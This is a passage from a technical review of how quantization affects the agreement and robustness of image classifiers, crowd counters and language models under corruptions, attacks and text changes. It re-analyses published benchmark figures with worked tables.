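| LeNet-1 | 4.1 | Not tested | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| LeNet-5 | 2.9 | Not tested | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Fog has the highest ratio of any mutation on all three networks, and lowered contrast comes second on ResNet-20. Fog also reduces contrast, because it lays a pale pattern over both dark and light areas. Both results fit the hypothesis that low contrast crowds activations onto fewer grid points.

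This evidence is weak because the pattern was noticed in the finished counts rather than predicted, and because ResNet-20's ratios for fog and contrast each rest on fewer than 50 disagreements at 16 bits. If the 16-bit counts partly reflect a conversion fault, the ratios mix the effects of that fault with those of rounding. Measuring the score errors directly on clear and foggy images would give better evidence.

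### Separating smaller margins from larger errors

An image change that leaves the full-precision model unsure will increase its disagreements with almost any slightly different copy, whether or not quantization made the difference. *One Model, Two Precisions* shows this in a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits changed 51% of its answers, which was no more disruptive than adding random noise of the same overall size to the weights. The noise changed between 45% and 68% of answers, depending on the noise drawn.

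The ranking of image changes by disagreements may reflect the original model's weaknesses more than the effects of quantization. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, compared each model's answers before and after an image change while keeping precision the same. For Qwen3-VL-8B, spatial and resampling changes turned more right answers into wrong ones than even severe changes of light and colour did. Flipping the picture upside down or inverting its colours spoiled about 10% to 15% of answers across several models. A count of disagreements between two precisions could easily reflect such an order. The disagreement ranking for photographs also resembles Xiao and colleagues' ranking by lost accuracy, in which glass blur and impulse noise were among the worst changes and brightness was the mildest.

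Comparing images with equal margins would remove much of this confound:

1. Run the original on the clear and the mutated images, and record each raw-score margin.
2. Group the images by margin, with the narrowest groups near zero.
3. Run one quantized model on all of them, and calculate the disagreement rate in each group.
4. Apply the clear images' rates to the mutated images' groups. The result is the number of disagreements that smaller margins alone would cause.

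The following invented test has 10,000 clear and 10,000 foggy images.

| Original's margin | Clear images | Disagreements | Rate | Foggy images | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 1,500 | 420 | 28% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| Above 2 | 9,000 | 0 | 0% | 5,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 48 | 0.48% | 10,000 | 480 | 4.80% |

Fog increases the number of disagreements from 48 to 480. If the networks disagreed on foggy images as often as on clear images with similar margins, there would be 330 disagreements (20% of 1,500 plus 1% of 3,000). Smaller margins therefore account for 282 of the 432 additional disagreements. The other 150 occur because the networks disagree more often on foggy images even when the margins are similar, which suggests that fog also made the errors larger.

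The groups need to be narrower. Within the lowest group, foggy images might cluster near zero while clear ones cluster near 0.5, and that alone would raise the disagreement rate for foggy images. The margin also leaves out the third and fourth classes. If fog brings several classes close to the top, there are more ways for an error to change the answer at the same margin.

Measured errors can show which margins need narrow groups. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a small vision transformer with its 8-bit version 964,920 times and recorded the largest score error for each image. That error was at most 0.033 in 99.9% of cases. An answer can change only if the original margin is no more than twice the image's largest error, and every changed answer met this condition. For nearly all images in such a model, the answer can therefore change only if the margin is below about 0.07.

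Hu and colleagues showed that small margins predict disagreements, but they did not publish rates by margin for each mutation. Those rates could be calculated from their data without a new experiment if the original model's scores were kept. The random-noise experiment suggests another control, which is to rank the mutations by number of disagreements for a copy with noisy weights. If the order is the same as for the quantized model, it isn't specific to quantization.

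### Natural changes: other camera traps and other reviews

Pictures from unfamiliar camera traps differ in background, lighting and mix of animals at the same time. They can be used to test whether natural changes cause disagreements, but not to identify which change is responsible.

| Network | Test set | TF-8 | TF-16 | CM-8 | CM-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 2,830 | 167 | 2,035 | 34 |
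| DenseNet-121 | Other traps | 14,279 | 1,105 | 11,095 | 216 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 326 | 187 | 226 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | Other traps | 2,158 | 1,270 | 1,811 | 128 |

These are raw counts, and the sets differ in size. The ordinary set has 8,154 pictures. The paper doesn't give the size of the shifted set, but it must contain at least 14,279 pictures to produce 14,279 disagreements. The counts rise by a factor of 5.0 to 8.0, so if the shifted set is five times as large as the ordinary one, the disagreement rate for DenseNet-121 under 8-bit TensorFlow Lite hardly rose. The paper's 82% includes all eight comparisons as increases, although none of them establishes a higher rate.

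The film-review networks had few disagreements on any set of reviews. The largest change was for GRU on a set of customer reviews, where the count rose from 3 to 30 under 16-bit TensorFlow Lite and from 2 to 24 under 8-bit Core ML. On Yelp reviews, GRU's count rose to 9 and 8, respectively. LSTM's counts stayed between 6 and 14 under the same two versions. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these sets either.

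### Newer models, transformers and 4-bit versions

Later experiments include larger networks and lower precision, but they rarely count disagreements for each kind of image change. For vision transformers, Cha and colleagues reported harmful flips only as an average over 15 corruptions, and Rane used only unaltered photographs. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested quantized CLIP-type models on CIFAR-10-C but measured accuracy rather than disagreements. *CrowdCC* (2026) compared 26 crowd-counting networks at 32 and 8 bits under each of many corruptions, but these networks output a number of people, so there are no top labels to compare.

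Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, compared the 8-bit and full-precision outputs of three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16 on unaltered mammograms. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two models' lists of probabilities are identical and, like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is only a proxy for disagreement.

The mammogram results show why relying on one trained network is risky. The researchers trained each architecture three times, changing only the random starting values of its final layers and the order of the training images. For ViT-B/16, the number of images with a similarity below 0.8 was 94, 16 and 4 out of 384. Each of Hu and colleagues' columns comes from a single network. Their columns agree closely, which suggests that the ranking of mutations is more stable than the totals, but repeated training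 would be needed to confirm this.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 pictures before and after blurring them. Blur lowered the 4-bit version's accuracy from 100% to 97% and left the 16-bit version's at 97%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that quantization reduces robustness to blur. But they chose the pictures partly because the 4-bit version got them right before blurring, so its accuracy could only stay the same or fall. The two versions disagreed on three of the clear pictures. Each made three mistakes on the blurred pictures, so they may have disagreed on anywhere from none to six, and the result doesn't show whether blur increased disagreements.

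At 4 bits, vision transformers can also disagree with their originals much more often before any mutation. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) quantized four of them to 4 bits, and they lost between 11.9 and just over 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Each must therefore have disagreed with its original on at least that share of those images, whereas fog produced a disagreement rate of 5.4% on LeNet-1. Because errors are so large at 4 bits, matching by margin would probably explain less of any increase under fog or blur than it would at 8 bits.

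## Accuracy lost to each corruption, compared with the original model

Few studies count disagreements for each type of image change, but many report a quantized model's accuracy under each corruption. Accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed, but if a study tested both models, its results can show whether a corruption lowers the quantized model's accuracy more than the original's.

For the *RobustMQ* benchmark, Xiao and colleagues quantized ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX600M to 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits. They used three kinds of quantization-aware training: DoReFa, which clips activations to between 0 and 1; PACT, which learns the clipping point; and LSQ, which learns the distance between quantization levels. Twelve of the 48 quantized networks, including nine of the twelve 2-bit ones, never learned to classify properly, so the researchers left them out. They tested the rest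 on the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities.

### The raw ranking

Impulse noise lowered accuracy most on ResNet18, ResNet50 and RegNetX600M, and glass blur lowered it most on MobileNetV2. Brightness lowered accuracy least on all four models. Averaged over the quantized versions of ResNet18, impulse noise removed 76.32% of the accuracy on clear photographs, and brightness removed 16.27%. On MobileNetV2, glass blur removed 72.96% and brightness 17.39%.

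*Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper from the same group, reports an average decrease of "about 50%" for impulse noise and "about 10%" for brightness. These are evidently percentage points, because the longer paper's ResNet18 results show losses of 53 and 11 points, which are 76% and 16% of the accuracy on uncorrupted photographs.

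The workshop paper also gives ResNet18's average accuracy over all 15 corruptions. The original scored 32.78% and the 8-bit versions about 31.7%. The two 2-bit versions that converged scored 23.30% (DoReFa) and 26.42% (LSQ). The paper concludes that quantized models, especially 2-bit ones, are more vulnerable to corruption. But the 2-bit DoReFa version trailed the original by 8.75 points on clear photographs and 9.48 points on corrupted ones, so corruption widened the gap by only 0.73 points.

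The ranking of corruptions has a similar problem. Impulse noise also lowers the full-precision ResNet18's accuracy the most, and brightness lowers it the least, so the ranking for a quantized model mostly reflects how each corruption affects the original network.

### Excess accuracy loss

Subtracting the original's loss leaves the part that came with quantization:

excess accuracy loss = (quantized accuracy on clear images − quantized accuracy on corrupted images) − (original accuracy on clear images − original accuracy on corrupted images).

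Under impulse noise, the original ResNet18's accuracy fell from 71.06% to 19.76%, a loss of 51.30 points. The 8-bit DoReFa version's accuracy fell from 71.51% to 17.88%, a loss of 53.63 points. The quantized version's excess loss is therefore 2.33 points. This value would be zero if both versions lost the same amount and negative if the original lost more.

The longer paper gives ResNet18's accuracy under all 15 corruptions, which is enough to calculate the excess loss for each. The table shows losses in percentage points, averaged over the three training methods (two at 2 bits).

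| Corruption | Original's loss | 8-bit loss | Excess, 8 bits | Excess, 4 bits | Excess, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 42.7 | 45.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Pixelation | 31.5 | 33.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Zoom blur | 41.3 | 43.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.3 | 53.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 40.7 | 42.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | 36.7 | 38.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
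| Fog | 34.3 | 36.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Glass blur | 49.2 | 50.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −2.6 |
| Snow | 44.2 | 45.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Shot noise | 47.2 | 48.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 32.6 | 33.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.7 |
| Frost | 41.1 | 41.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| JPEG | 25.3 | 25.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.2 | 45.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Brightness | 11.0 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
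| Average | 38.3 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The corruptions fall in nearly the same order whether ranked by the original model's accuracy loss or the 8-bit model's, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Ranking them by excess loss gives a very different order, and its correlation with the original's loss is only 0.22. Glass blur drops from second to eighth and Gaussian noise from fourth to fourteenth, while pixelation rises from thirteenth to second. Impulse noise stays near the top and brightness stays last.

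The 8-bit excess losses are all small. The largest is for defocus blur, which lowers the original's accuracy by 42.7 points and that of the 8-bit versions by 2.7 points more. Someone choosing between an 8-bit ResNet18 and its original for use in bad weather would learn much more from the original's losses than from the excess losses.

### Rounding or the extra training?

The 8-bit versions averaged 71.42% on clear photographs, slightly more than the original's 71.06%. Rounding is unlikely to improve accuracy by itself, so the gain probably comes from the 8-bit versions' extra training. That training may also have made the networks a little worse on corrupted photographs, in which case some of the "excess" comes from the training rather than from using fewer bits.

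The effect of bit width gives some reason to suspect this. An 8-bit grid is about 17 times finer than a 4-bit grid over the same range. If rounding caused most of the excess at 8 bits, the excess at 4 bits should be much larger, but it is at most about twice as large. The next table averages over all 15 corruptions and over the training methods that worked.

| Network | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
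|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet50 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.9 (LSQ only) |
| RegNetX600M | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | None converged |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | None converged |

Quantization-aware training also teaches a network to tolerate rounding, which could flatten the trend. The comparison lacks a control copy of each network that had the same extra training without rounding, so the extra accuracy lost by the 8-bit networks can't be treated as a measure of quantization's effect.

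Comparing the 4-bit and 8-bit versions avoids most of this difficulty, since both had extra training. From 8 bits to 4, ResNet18's excess loss rose by 1.5 points for contrast, 0.7 for fog, 0.6 for pixelation and 0.5 for defocus blur. For every other corruption, it either rose by at most about 0.1 or fell. The rise for contrast was large with PACT (from 1.2 to 4.0 points) and DoReFa (from 1.4 to 2.7), but small with LSQ (from 2.9 to 3.1).

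Fog and lowered contrast also had the highest ratios of 8-bit to 16-bit disagreements on ResNet-20 in the counts by Hu and colleagues. The two results come from different networks, image collections and kinds of quantization, so together they are better evidence than either alone for the hypothesis that low contrast crowds activations onto fewer grid points. However, the benchmark reports one figure per setting with no repeated training runs, and another run could easily move these differences by a few tenths of a point.

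### Points or proportions at 2 bits

At 2 bits, the excess for glass blur is −2.6 points, so the original appears to lose more accuracy than the quantized network. The original gets only 21.88% right under glass blur, which leaves much less accuracy to lose, and the 2-bit DoReFa version's gap behind it shrinks from 8.75 points on clear photographs to 5.39 points.

Xiao and colleagues divide each model's accuracy loss by its own accuracy on clear photographs. By that measure, glass blur hurts the 2-bit versions of ResNet18 more than the original, which keeps 31% of its accuracy, compared with 28% for the LSQ version and 26% for the DoReFa version. Over all 15 corruptions, the original keeps 46%, the 8-bit versions about 44%, the 2-bit LSQ version 40% and the 2-bit DoReFa version 37%.

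Both measures are valid, but they can show opposite effects once quantization has lowered accuracy on clear images by several points. At 8 bits, the quantized and original networks have almost the same accuracy on clear images, so the choice of measure hardly matters. Anyone who claims that 2-bit networks are "less robust" to a particular corruption needs to specify which measure they used.

### Image sequences and displacement

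The 15 standard corruptions do not include displacement, which the benchmark covers with ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which the image changes gradually over more than 30 frames. The table gives ResNet18's flip probabilities in percent, averaged over the three training methods. Flip probability measures how often a model's prediction changes from one frame to the next, not how often the quantized model disagrees with the original.

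| Sequence | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | Increase at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 20.7 | 20.7 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.4 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 2.2 |
| Scaling | 14.5 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| Snow | 9.1 | 10.2 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Rotation | 9.0 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Motion blur | 7.6 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| Translation | 6.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| Tilt | 5.0 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
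| Zoom blur | 4.9 | 6.4 | 16.4 | 11.5 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |

According to the paper, shot noise is the most harmful sequence and brightness the least, but this is again true of the original model as well. At 4 bits, shot noise has the smallest increase over the original of all ten sequences, and zoom blur has the largest.

A likely reason is that consecutive noisy frames already differ so much that the original often changes its answer. In a slow zoom or a gradual brightening, the original's scores move smoothly and its answer is stable, but the coarsely quantized model's scores move in jumps, and a jump near a tie can switch the answer back and forth. The four kinds of displacement fall in between, with increases of 3.7 to 6.4 points. That fits with moving an image adding little to the rounding error, but step sizes differ between sequences, so the ranking is uncertain.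 At 8 bits, no sequence rises by more than about 1.5 points.

### Decoding and resizing

Software has to decode and resize a photograph before a network can classify it. Xiao and colleagues tested three decoders and eleven combinations of resizing method and image library. For any one version of ResNet18, changing the decoder changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

Nearest-neighbour resizing with the Pillow library lowered the original model's accuracy by 1.9 points and that of the 8-bit versions by 5.5. This 3.6-point difference is larger than for any of the 15 corruptions at 8 bits, although the change is almost invisible to a person. Lanczos resizing, a smoother method, produced almost the same difference (3.7 points) with the OpenCV library. The effect of a method can also vary between libraries. Cubic resizing lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit versions by 0.7 points in Pillow and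 3.6 in OpenCV.

The excess for nearest-neighbour resizing was 3.6 points at 8 bits, 3.5 at 6 and 3.7 at 4, and rose to 5.1 only at 2 bits, so low precision is probably not the main cause. A more natural explanation is that the extra training fitted the networks to one way of resizing. Under either explanation, the paper's advice to prepare images in the same way during training and on the device is sound, and it is easier to follow than most remedies for fog.

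### Crowd counting, with a 16-bit control

*CrowdCC* used post-training quantization, so its quantized networks had no extra training that could affect the comparison. The researchers used Nvidia's TensorRT to run each of the 26 crowd-counting networks at 32, 16 and 8 bits on the 2,432 test images from four datasets, under 23 corruptions at three strengths. They calibrated the 8-bit versions on clean training images. Where a corruption cropped out or hid people, they subtracted those people from the correct count.

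The error E is the average number of people by which a network miscounts. The study measures how much corruption increases it, relative to the error on clear pictures at the same precision:

relative degradation = 100 × (E_corrupted − E_clear) / E_clear.

The precision effect is the relative degradation at 8 bits minus the relative degradation at 32 bits. It is the proportional version of excess accuracy loss.

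The 16-bit versions served as a control. Across the 104 pairings of network and collection, the median absolute shift in relative degradation was 0.04 percentage points when changing from 32 to 16 bits and 1.91 points when changing from 32 to 8 bits. The 8-bit shift was larger in 102 of the pairings. Lowering the precision and recompiling the network is therefore not enough on its own to explain the 8-bit shifts.

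The shifts had no consistent direction. Relative degradation fell in 60 pairings and rose in 44, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time. On ResNet18, by contrast, 44 of the 45 excess losses at 8 bits were positive. Counting people and classifying photographs are different tasks, but the contrast is consistent with the suspicion that extra training may have caused part of the ResNet18 excess.

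Relative degradation can fall even when a network does worse on corrupted images. On the ShanghaiTech B dataset, corruption raised the average error of the GCHF network from 7.1 to 14.2 people at 32 bits, and from 8.3 to 14.6 at 8 bits. Relative degradation fell from 100% to 77%, although the 8-bit version had larger errors on both clear and corrupted images.

The next table compares eight of the 23 corruptions. The relative degradations are averages over the four collections. The typical shift is the median size of the precision effect, and the last column gives the median of the signed effect.

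| Corruption | Degradation, 32 bits (%) | Degradation, 8 bits (%) | Typical shift (points) | Median with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur of distant areas | 99 | 94 | 6.01 | −1.08 |
| Overexposed highlights | 86 | 86 | 3.66 | −0.52 |
| Haze | 84 | 81 | 3.86 | −0.88 |
| Gaussian noise | 82 | 83 | 5.91 | +0.58 |
| Lens flare | 66 | 63 | 2.87 | −1.39 |
| H.264 video compression | 32 | 32 | 3.82 | −0.01 |
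| Cropped field of view | 16 | 34 | 1.93 | +0.30 |
| Cast shadow | 12 | 10 | 1.07 | −0.23 |

The corruptions rank in nearly the same order at 32 and 8 bits, with a rank correlation of about 0.97 over all 23. Gaussian noise and haze swap third and fourth place. Only the cropped field of view moves far, rising from 19th to 13th, because its average on ShanghaiTech B jumped from 49% to 117%. The median shift for this corruption is only 0.30 points, so a few extreme cases must be responsible. The most extreme is MCNN, the smallest network in the study.

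Blur of distant areas, Gaussian noise, haze and H.264 compression have the largest typical shifts. Blur, noise and haze are also among the four most damaging corruptions at full precision, and greater damage leaves more room for a shift in either direction. H.264 compression ranks only 13th by damage but fourth by shift, so 8-bit counters seem unusually sensitive to it, although some gain and others lose.

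ShanghaiTech B strongly influences the ranking because the networks miscount its clear pictures by only about eight people, so any added error looks large as a percentage. Blurring distant areas raised the error by 320% there and by 22% to 29% on the other three collections. Without ShanghaiTech B, Gaussian noise would rank first and the blur about eighth.

These differences can affect which network to choose. On the ShanghaiTech A dataset, STEERER-HRNet had the lowest average error under corruption at 32 bits, while PET had the lowest at 8 bits.

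### Vision transformers and object detectors

Accuracy figures for quantized transformers are more scattered. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026), which presents a method for repairing quantized vision models on robots, is the most relevant work. The paper tests DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, with its weights converted to 4 bits without further training. On images with lowered contrast, at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the 4-bit version was 5.62 points less accurate than the original. It also lost more than 4 points on sketches of familiar objects.

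According to the paper, the loss on ordinary test photographs is small enough that a developer would call the conversion a success, so most of the 5.62 points is probably excess loss. Contrast was also the corruption on which ResNet18 lost the most accuracy in the move from 8 to 4 bits. But the paper shows its worst cases for only a selection of corruptions, so we can infer little about the others. Because only the weights were quantized, activations crowding together on a rounding grid can't explain the loss either. It would have to come from small margins or larger effects of the weight errors.

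A 6-bit ViT-B that Cha and colleagues tested also did worst on low contrast. After they corrected its activations, it correctly classified 37.5% of the low-contrast photographs at the highest severity, 40.6% of those with glass blur, 47.3% of those with impulse noise and 76.9% of the brightened ones. Brightness is again the mildest corruption, but impulse noise is far from the worst. These figures cover only the corrected quantized model, so they rank the corruptions by its accuracy but don't show how much more accuracy it lost than the original.

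On corrupted photographs, the uncorrected 8-bit ViT-B is 1.2 points less accurate than the original. On clear ones, it loses at most 1.08 points, because its rate of harmful flips is 1.08%. Assuming that quantization didn't improve accuracy on clear photographs, the average excess is between about 0.1 and 1.2 points.

Below 6 bits, a model can lose too much accuracy on clear photographs for the subtraction to be useful. The four transformers in *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* were fairly robust at 8 and 6 bits and lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary images only at 4 bits. The two trained on a larger image collection lost the most, and one of them had been the most accurate of the four at full precision. High accuracy at full precision therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's 4-bit version will be the best choice.

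*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested YOLO detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, on noise, blur and compression. The detectors came in several sizes and were converted to 16 and 8 bits. Static 8-bit conversion lowered the standard detection score by roughly 3% to 7% on clear pictures. The researchers then calibrated the detectors on a mixture of clear and degraded pictures so that the integer range would cover both, but this brought no consistent improvement across most models and degradations. That result suggests that clipping of unfamiliar activations was not the main problem.

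### Do low-bit models resist attacks?

For adversarial attacks, Xiao and colleagues report the opposite trend, in which fewer bits give more protection. They attacked each version of each network separately, with full access to it. FGSM takes a single step in the most damaging direction, based on the network's gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several stronger attacks. The last column of the table counts a photograph only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in the set, including PGD attacks with other limits on the total change.

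| Version of ResNet18 | Clear | FGSM | PGD | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.06% | 26.36% | 13.96% | 1.30% |
| 8-bit DoReFa | 71.51% | 25.79% | 13.03% | 1.49% |
| 8-bit LSQ | 71.31% | 31.07% | 16.21% | 1.36% |
| 4-bit PACT | 70.41% | 36.49% | 25.06% | 4.03% |
| 4-bit LSQ | 70.52% | 35.95% | 21.27% | 1.78% |
| 2-bit DoReFa | 62.31% | 37.66% | 26.61% | 5.55% |
| 2-bit LSQ | 65.97% | 46.85% | 33.01% | 3.73% |

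The usual objection is that rounding can hide the gradient and make a quantized model look safer than it is. FGSM and PGD use the gradient to estimate how each pixel affects the scores. On a quantized model they rely on a substitute gradient, such as the straight-through estimator, which may point in a poor direction. The attack can then miss a damaging change close to the original input.

The table shows one sign of this problem. The 2-bit LSQ version beat the 2-bit DoReFa version by 9 points under FGSM and by 6 under PGD, but fell behind it under all attacks together. The paper notes that LSQ does better under FGSM and PGD and worse under AutoAttack. Gradient-based attacks evidently overstated LSQ's resistance. The LSQ version's lead over the original shrank from about 20 points under FGSM to 2.4 under all attacks together, although some of that is unavoidable when every score is close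 to zero.

Hidden gradients may not explain all of the protection from quantization. Under the full set of attacks, the 2-bit DoReFa version still classified about four times as many photographs correctly as the original did, and a 2-bit ResNet50 classified 11.12% correctly, against 3.01% for its original. At 8 bits, the level most phones use, quantization gave practically no protection.

Building attacks on the original model and then trying them on the quantized one avoids the gradient problem, because the original's gradients are intact. However, Tian and colleagues and Bernhard and colleagues got conflicting results with this method. A search that uses only the quantized model's outputs would test that model more directly, since it needs no gradients.

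The attacks in the table were also extremely small. FGSM could change each pixel by at most 0.5/255, half the distance between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image file. Saving the attacked photograph in such a file would erase most or all of the change. With medium and large changes, accuracy fell almost to zero for both the original and the quantized versions.

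## Changes to text and quantized language models

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A typing error replaces whole tokens, so it can't be varied smoothly the way blur in an image can. Researchers instead measure the strength of a text change by the number of edits. The table lists the main kinds of text change.

| Change | Example | How the correct answer could change |
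|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "Frence" for "France" | One wrong letter can produce a different word or name |
| Random capitals | "capital oF France" | "US" and "us" mean different things |
| Synonyms | "specified" for "given" | Two words may differ in a technical sense |
| Paraphrase | Translation into German and back | A qualifier may disappear |
| Reordered answer options | Option A moves to position B | One option may be "both A and B" |
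| Renamed variables in code | "total" becomes "x1" | The new name may already be in use |

Typing errors resemble image noise. Reordering the options resembles image displacement, since it moves the content without rewriting it. Synonyms and paraphrase have no close counterpart in images.

In software engineering, metamorphic testing compares a model's answers before and after an input change, so testers don't need to know the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, lists changes used to test models that process code, including renaming variables, reordering statements and adding lines that never run. Each change must leave a valid program that does the same thing.

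### Keeping the correct answer the same

A single word can reverse the meaning of a question, whereas light fog hardly ever changes what a picture shows. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) therefore sorts text changes by their expected effect. Typing errors and synonyms should leave the answer the same, while antonyms and added negations should change it. Removing sentences is also listed as a change that should leave the answer the same, but this holds only if the answer didn't depend on them.

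Automatic rewriting can change a question's meaning unnoticed. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) translated programming tasks into German and back. One task asked for a function to check whether a tuple, a fixed list of values, "has any none value". After translation, it asked for a function to check whether the tuple "has no value". These requests differ because None is a particular value that a Python tuple can contain. The quantized models wrote the originally intended function and the full-precision ones did not, which the paper presents as a success for the quantized models. But a model that followed the new wording exactly would have failed the test.

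Checking by hand that transformed questions keep their meaning is slow. For *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), a certified professional checked every transformed question, and each model then answered 515 of them. Even a faithful paraphrase may change a question's difficulty. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points, but suggests that paraphrasing by a language model may make questions easier because it standardizes the wording.

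### Accuracy at full and reduced precision

Few studies apply these changes to the same language model at full and reduced precision, and those that do mostly measure accuracy rather than disagreement. Fang and colleagues give the clearest results for each kind of change. They tested 12 code-writing models from the LLaMA, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGen and StarCoder2 families, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, and quantized them to 8 and 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library. The tasks were Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a standard and a stricter set of tests.

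The researchers capitalized up to five random letters, replaced some words with synonyms, or translated the request into German and back. They left any code in the prompt unchanged, so they did not test renamed variables. For each comparison, they divided the original model's drop in pass rate by the quantized model's drop. A score above 1 means the quantized model's pass rate dropped less. The following counts group the paper's 126 comparisons by kind of change.

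| Change | Quantized model lost less | Original lost less | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| Synonyms | 23 | 18 | 1 |
| Translation and back | 22 | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 65 | 54 | 7 |

The counts are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that quantized models are often more robust. If neither version had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 65 to 54 would still occur about a third of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because each problem set appears twice with different tests. The counts also don't distinguish the three kinds of change. The paper's abstract says quantized models were more robust in 51.59% of comparisons, which matches the table, but its conclusion says 59.72%.

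The scores are also unstable when losses are small. One HumanEval score, 5.999, would result if the change made the original fail six more of the 164 problems and the quantized model fail one more. The choice of model seems to matter more than the kind of change. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost less at full precision in 11 of its 12 comparisons, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model of similar size, lost less after quantization in nearly all of its comparisons. This pair doesn't fit well with the paper's suggestion that quantization helps small models and harms large ones.

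Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 15 kinds of text change, including typing errors, emoji, slang and words translated into other languages. They quantized the models to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits with several methods. On trivia questions with these changes, the accuracy of 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to the original's. With three of the methods (GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ), the entropy of the model's token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than in the original.

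Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization improves robustness, but the improvement they report is mainly in this use of entropy as a warning. They show the results for each kind of change only in charts, without exact numbers. Their finding that 4 bits work best is based on models that take up equal memory, so they compare a 4-bit model with a smaller 16-bit one and not only with its own original. The strength of the changes is also a concern, because they made either 4 or 16 edits, and 16 typing errors could make a 30-character question such as "What is the capital of France?" unreadable.

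Results for reworded prompts are just as inconsistent. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 with five wordings of a task. For many combinations of model and quantization, the wording determined whether quantization increased or reduced biased answers and refusals to choose. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit with 4-bit versions, without a full-precision original, on tasks where a software tool fails and the model has to recover. The 8-bit Qwen was 50 points worse than the 4-bit one under one prompt and 35 points better under another. The 8-bit Llama led by 20.2 points under one prompt and by no more than 4.4 under the other four. A study with a single prompt could have reported any of these results as the effect of precision.

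*OWL* (2025) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B on filling in missing names in passages from novels, both in English and translated into other languages. Reducing the weights to 8 or 4 bits changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points in every language group. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that prompts encouraging a model to lie made its answers unstable at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits. However, such prompts change the instruction, so the answer isn't expected to stay the same.

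### How one changed token alters the rest of an answer

A text classifier returns one label, so disagreements are as simple to count as with images, and Hu and colleagues counted them for film reviews. A language model, however, writes an answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For example, if "First" and "The" are nearly tied as the opening word of a solution, a small rounding error can make the quantized model start with "The" while the original starts with "First". The two models then continue different texts, so their answers can diverge further even if no later rounding error changes which token is chosen.

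Longer answers give more chances for a token to change. If every token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a one-token answer would stay the same 99% of the time, and a 100-token answer only 37% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, and most have large margins, but comparing whole texts will still find many differences that don't matter. In one example from Fang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and its quantized version both solved an unaltered task correctly but used different Python expressions to check whether an item is a list. A text comparison would count this as a disagreement.

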